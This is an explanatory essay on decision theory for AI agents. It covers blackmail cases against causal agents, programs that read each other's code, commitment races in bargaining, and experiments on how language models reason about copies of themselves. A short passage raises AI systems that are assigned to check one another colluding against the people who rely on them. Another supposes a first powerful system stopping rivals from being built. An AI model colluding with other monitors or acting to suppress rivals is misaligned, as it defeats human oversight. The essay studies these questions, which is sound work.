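Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show what an agent can't fix by rewriting itself. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by paying him $100 million. The researcher is honest, dislikes risk and can perfectly predict the behavior of any program whose code he has. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

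Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the system knows he will steal its code, CDT recommends that it first rewrite itself to refuse. He would then read the new code and leave the system alone.

In a version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher works from the system's original code. The system can rewrite itself after he obtains this code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows this and takes it into account. The table shows the system's losses in millions of dollars.

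| | He expects payment and releases the virus | He expects refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its code and would pay | 100 | 0 |
| It rewrites itself to refuse | 150 | 0 |

The researcher bases his prediction on the old code, which the system can no longer change. The rewrite therefore can't causally prevent the threat, and it costs another $50 million if the threat comes, so CDT recommends against it. The researcher can work this out from the original code, so he releases the virus and collects his $100 million.

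The system might even pay to remain exploitable. Suppose its engineers offer to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay the researcher, and it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to avoid the patch. It would then lose a total of $149 million, while a system whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

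The researcher needs to be fairly sure that his victim will pay, though not certain, because a refusal costs him $150 million. If he cared only about his average profit, he would release the virus when he thought the chance of payment was above 60%. Because he dislikes risk, he needs a higher chance than that.

A causalist can say that the system made the best of a bad situation, as she says about the victim of ordinary blackmail. But her defense in the ordinary case relied partly on the fact that CDT recommends becoming someone who refuses, which let her blame the victim's losses on the difficulty of changing. In Retro Blackmail, the system can change without difficulty before it receives any threat, and CDT recommends against changing.

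Rewriting itself earlier would not help the system either, because the researcher has its original code. Only its programmers could have fixed the problem. The case is rather special because a blackmailer who obtains a later version will see any changes the system has already made. But old versions of software often survive in backups, and anyone who obtains one can set up the same trap for changes made after it.

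Soares and Fallenstein think that avoiding the trap requires two changes to CDT. Choosing policies instead of single acts is enough to make the agent refuse ordinary blackmail, but not Retro Blackmail. To refuse that too, the agent must reason as if its choice determined the output of every copy of its algorithm, including the one the researcher is studying, as functional decision theory prescribes. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of this kind of reasoning.

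Evidential decision theory is no safer from blackmailers. In another of their examples, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the system $150 million. The researcher knows whether there is a scandal, and he sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the system will pay, or there is one and he predicts that it won't. The message explains all this. An evidentialist pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. A causal agent refuses and loses only $0.6 million on average.

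### Programs that read each other

Rewriting itself helps a program only if other agents respond to the change, and they can do this most easily if they can read its code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other one before it chooses an act. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give the condition formally. If the players submit a and b, and U₁ is the first player's payoff, then

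U₁(a, b) ≥ U₁(a′, b) for every program a′

and the same must hold for the second player.

One of Tennenholtz's programs, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The table gives the first player's payoffs in the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

| | The other submits CliqueBot | The other always cooperates | The other always defects |
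|---|---|---|---|
| She submits CliqueBot | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| She always cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| She always defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2, and a player who switched to either of the other programs would get 1 or 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. A causalist can reach it by her own reasoning, because her choice of program now affects what the other program does. Among these three programs, CliqueBot is never worse for her than the others, whatever the other player submits. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

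CliqueBot is fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the mathematician Andrew Critch points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs.

More recent programs look at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can take advantage of it.

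When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch and others showed that both cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it, and both would cooperate. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional, and by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can then prove that both cooperate.

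*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and the rest then cooperate too. If ε is 5%, someone who submits a program that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, well below the 2 she could have had from mutual cooperation.

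### Does this take a different decision theory?

Critch concluded that CDT was inadequate for describing programs that reason about each other's code. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, finds this potentially misleading. He agrees that a causal agent will defect in a prisoner's dilemma where it can only cooperate or defect. But if the agent can submit a conditional program, it has an ordinary causal reason to do so, because the other program will read that program and respond.

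That seems right, provided that the agent submits its program in time to affect the other player's choice, as with any binding device.

Some commenters thought DiGiovanni was conceding the main point. One of them, interstice, argued that if causal agents do well by committing themselves to act as a rival theory recommends, there is pressure to adopt that theory. In interstice's example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicted that the agent would have paid the $100. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so CDT recommends making it.

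DiGiovanni replied that this gives an agent a reason to commit when the commitment will affect someone's prediction, but not a reason to hand over $100 if the agent never had a chance to commit and has just learned how the coin landed. In his view, agents do well by being the kind that others treat better after observing them, and gain nothing more by also acting as if they had influenced predictions they had no chance to influence.

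Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested that if agents that follow CDT often turn themselves into followers of a rival theory, it is broadly accurate to say the rival is outcompeting CDT. DiGiovanni compared this with the claim that consequentialism, the view that acts are right if they have the best consequences, defeats itself because people sometimes do more good by following rules. He thinks someone who adopts rules for their results is still a consequentialist.

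Much of this dispute is about what to call the agent after it commits. The two sides agree that a causal agent should stop deciding case by case when a commitment would change how others treat it. They disagree about cases like Retro Blackmail, where the agent can't affect the prediction. DiGiovanni thinks agents don't clearly do better by following a rival theory in such cases. He may be right, but an agent that many people can copy and study has more reason than a person to worry about these cases.

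### Races to commit

Conditional programs work well in the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DiGiovanni warns that bargaining is harder, since the players may prefer different agreements. Suppose two programs each demand a share of $100. Each gets what it demands if the total is at most $100, and otherwise both get nothing. If one has already committed to demanding $80, the other does best by demanding $20. Each program therefore does better by committing first if the other will adapt. But if both commit to $80 without checking the other's commitment, they get nothing.

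The gamble can still be rational. Suppose a program thinks there is a probability q that its opponent will take whatever is left, and that otherwise the opponent will insist on half. Demanding $80 is worth $80q, and demanding $50 is worth $50 for certain, so the larger demand is better if q is above 62.5%. DiGiovanni doesn't expect most agents to make aggressive demands, because more opponents will accept a fair one, but he thinks some might, especially if their values and beliefs are very different from ours.

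CDT can encourage this kind of haste, because an early commitment affects what others do. But changing the decision theory doesn't remove the incentive. An agent that acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning anything will ignore its opponent's demand, so that nobody can gain by committing first. If both agents do this, each must again make its demand without seeing the other's. An agent also can't assume that its opponent will be fair just because it is fair itself, since two agents may accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently or start with different beliefs.

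Interstice suggested that an agent could read its opponent's code, see that the opponent would refuse an excessive demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that the same reasoning helps whoever commits to the excessive demand, since the other side can read that commitment too.

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. Each agent lists fallback deals that get steadily worse for both, starting with the deal it thinks fair. It might begin with 100 units each, then accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two lists should meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than a fight, and neither agent gains by demanding more at the start. DiGiovanni likes these features but thinks an agent might refuse to take part if it expects its opponent to back down from a fight, because the procedure makes disagreement safer and encourages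 the opponent to ask for more.

### Copies that can't inspect each other

Agents often know that they are similar without being able to read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that learned more about each other could sustain more cooperation. If the programs learn nothing about each other, the players are in effect choosing acts in the ordinary game, where defection is better whatever the other player does.

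Causal and evidential agents again choose differently here. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent who is 90% likely to do whatever the agent does. With their payoffs, an evidential agent values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates. A causal agent defects however similar its opponent is. If the opponent is an exact copy, both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

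No outsider profits from this, and the causal agent can avoid it by rewriting itself before anyone copies its code. People may also prefer that the agent not rewrite itself this way. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another's work. If those systems cooperated with each other, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them.

### How dangerous is the remaining weakness?

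On an optimistic view, a superintelligent system with the goal of doing what is good for people, but which started out with CDT, would notice how others could exploit it and replace itself before it met a dangerous opponent. If it was the first system of its kind, it could also prevent anyone from building a rival capable of exploiting it. A system too weak to prevent this would leave people in danger whatever decision theory it followed.

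Yudkowsky disagrees because he thinks the successor would inherit the weakness. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. An agent that follows a theory like his could predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A causal agent would then offer $9.99 and keep one cent. It would regard the other agent's policy as something it can't change, so it would build a successor that makes the same offer and continues to lose nearly all the gains from trade.

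Yudkowsky's example requires an opponent whose policy doesn't depend on the successor's code. If the opponent read that code before settling on a policy, the causal agent would have good reason to build a successor that never offered more than $5, and the opponent would do better by accepting $5 than by refusing. So the opponent has to be committed to refusing $5 even from successors that will never offer more, and it loses money if it meets any. It also has to know that the successor descends from a causal agent, which the successor might hide. The example therefore shows that the weakness could persist, but not that opponents could usually profit from it.

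Yudkowsky also accepts that developers could probably get away with using CDT in a first powerful system, but the system would have to be restricted. It would have to consider only a limited range of nearby and fairly likely events, not be superintelligent in every field, and not be free to rewrite itself. The optimists imagine a system without these restrictions.

### How language models answer

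Today's AI systems don't clearly follow any decision theory, but researchers have asked language models many questions like Newcomb's problem. In an informal check in early 2026, reported in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, seven leading models all said they would take one box. For a University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, 15 models were given 64 such problems, and on average 84% of their 5,760 answers favored EDT over CDT.

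The most careful test is DTBench, from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes the test's 407 multiple-choice questions about situations involving predictions or near copies, and its 130 questions about which theory's advice a model prefers. Epoch AI reports that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of the first group correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. Anthropic has found that more capable models also tend to view EDT more favorably. But as members of the DTBench team explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, EDT and functional decision theory agree on nearly all the questions, so a high score for EDT may reflect sympathy for either theory.

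These tests measure what models say about mostly hypothetical choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose in a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers from each model at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and stopped cooperating above that level.

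A larger study, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, examined more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. It found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with another instance of themselves. The models therefore seem to respond to the correlation between choices, as an evidentialist would.

Training can push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1. The experimenters sampled answers in groups of 16, graded each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

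This procedure rewards defection even though a group that always cooperates does better than one that always defects. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages (7 − 8) / 15, or about −0.07, and each defector averages 16 / 15, or about 1.07. The gap is the same for any other mixture, so training favors defectors until none of the answers cooperate and they all score zero.

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The experimenters chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how strong it would be when companies train commercial models. Companies might also cancel it with later training. But developers could still move a model toward CDT without intending to, by rewarding each copy for doing better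 than the others.
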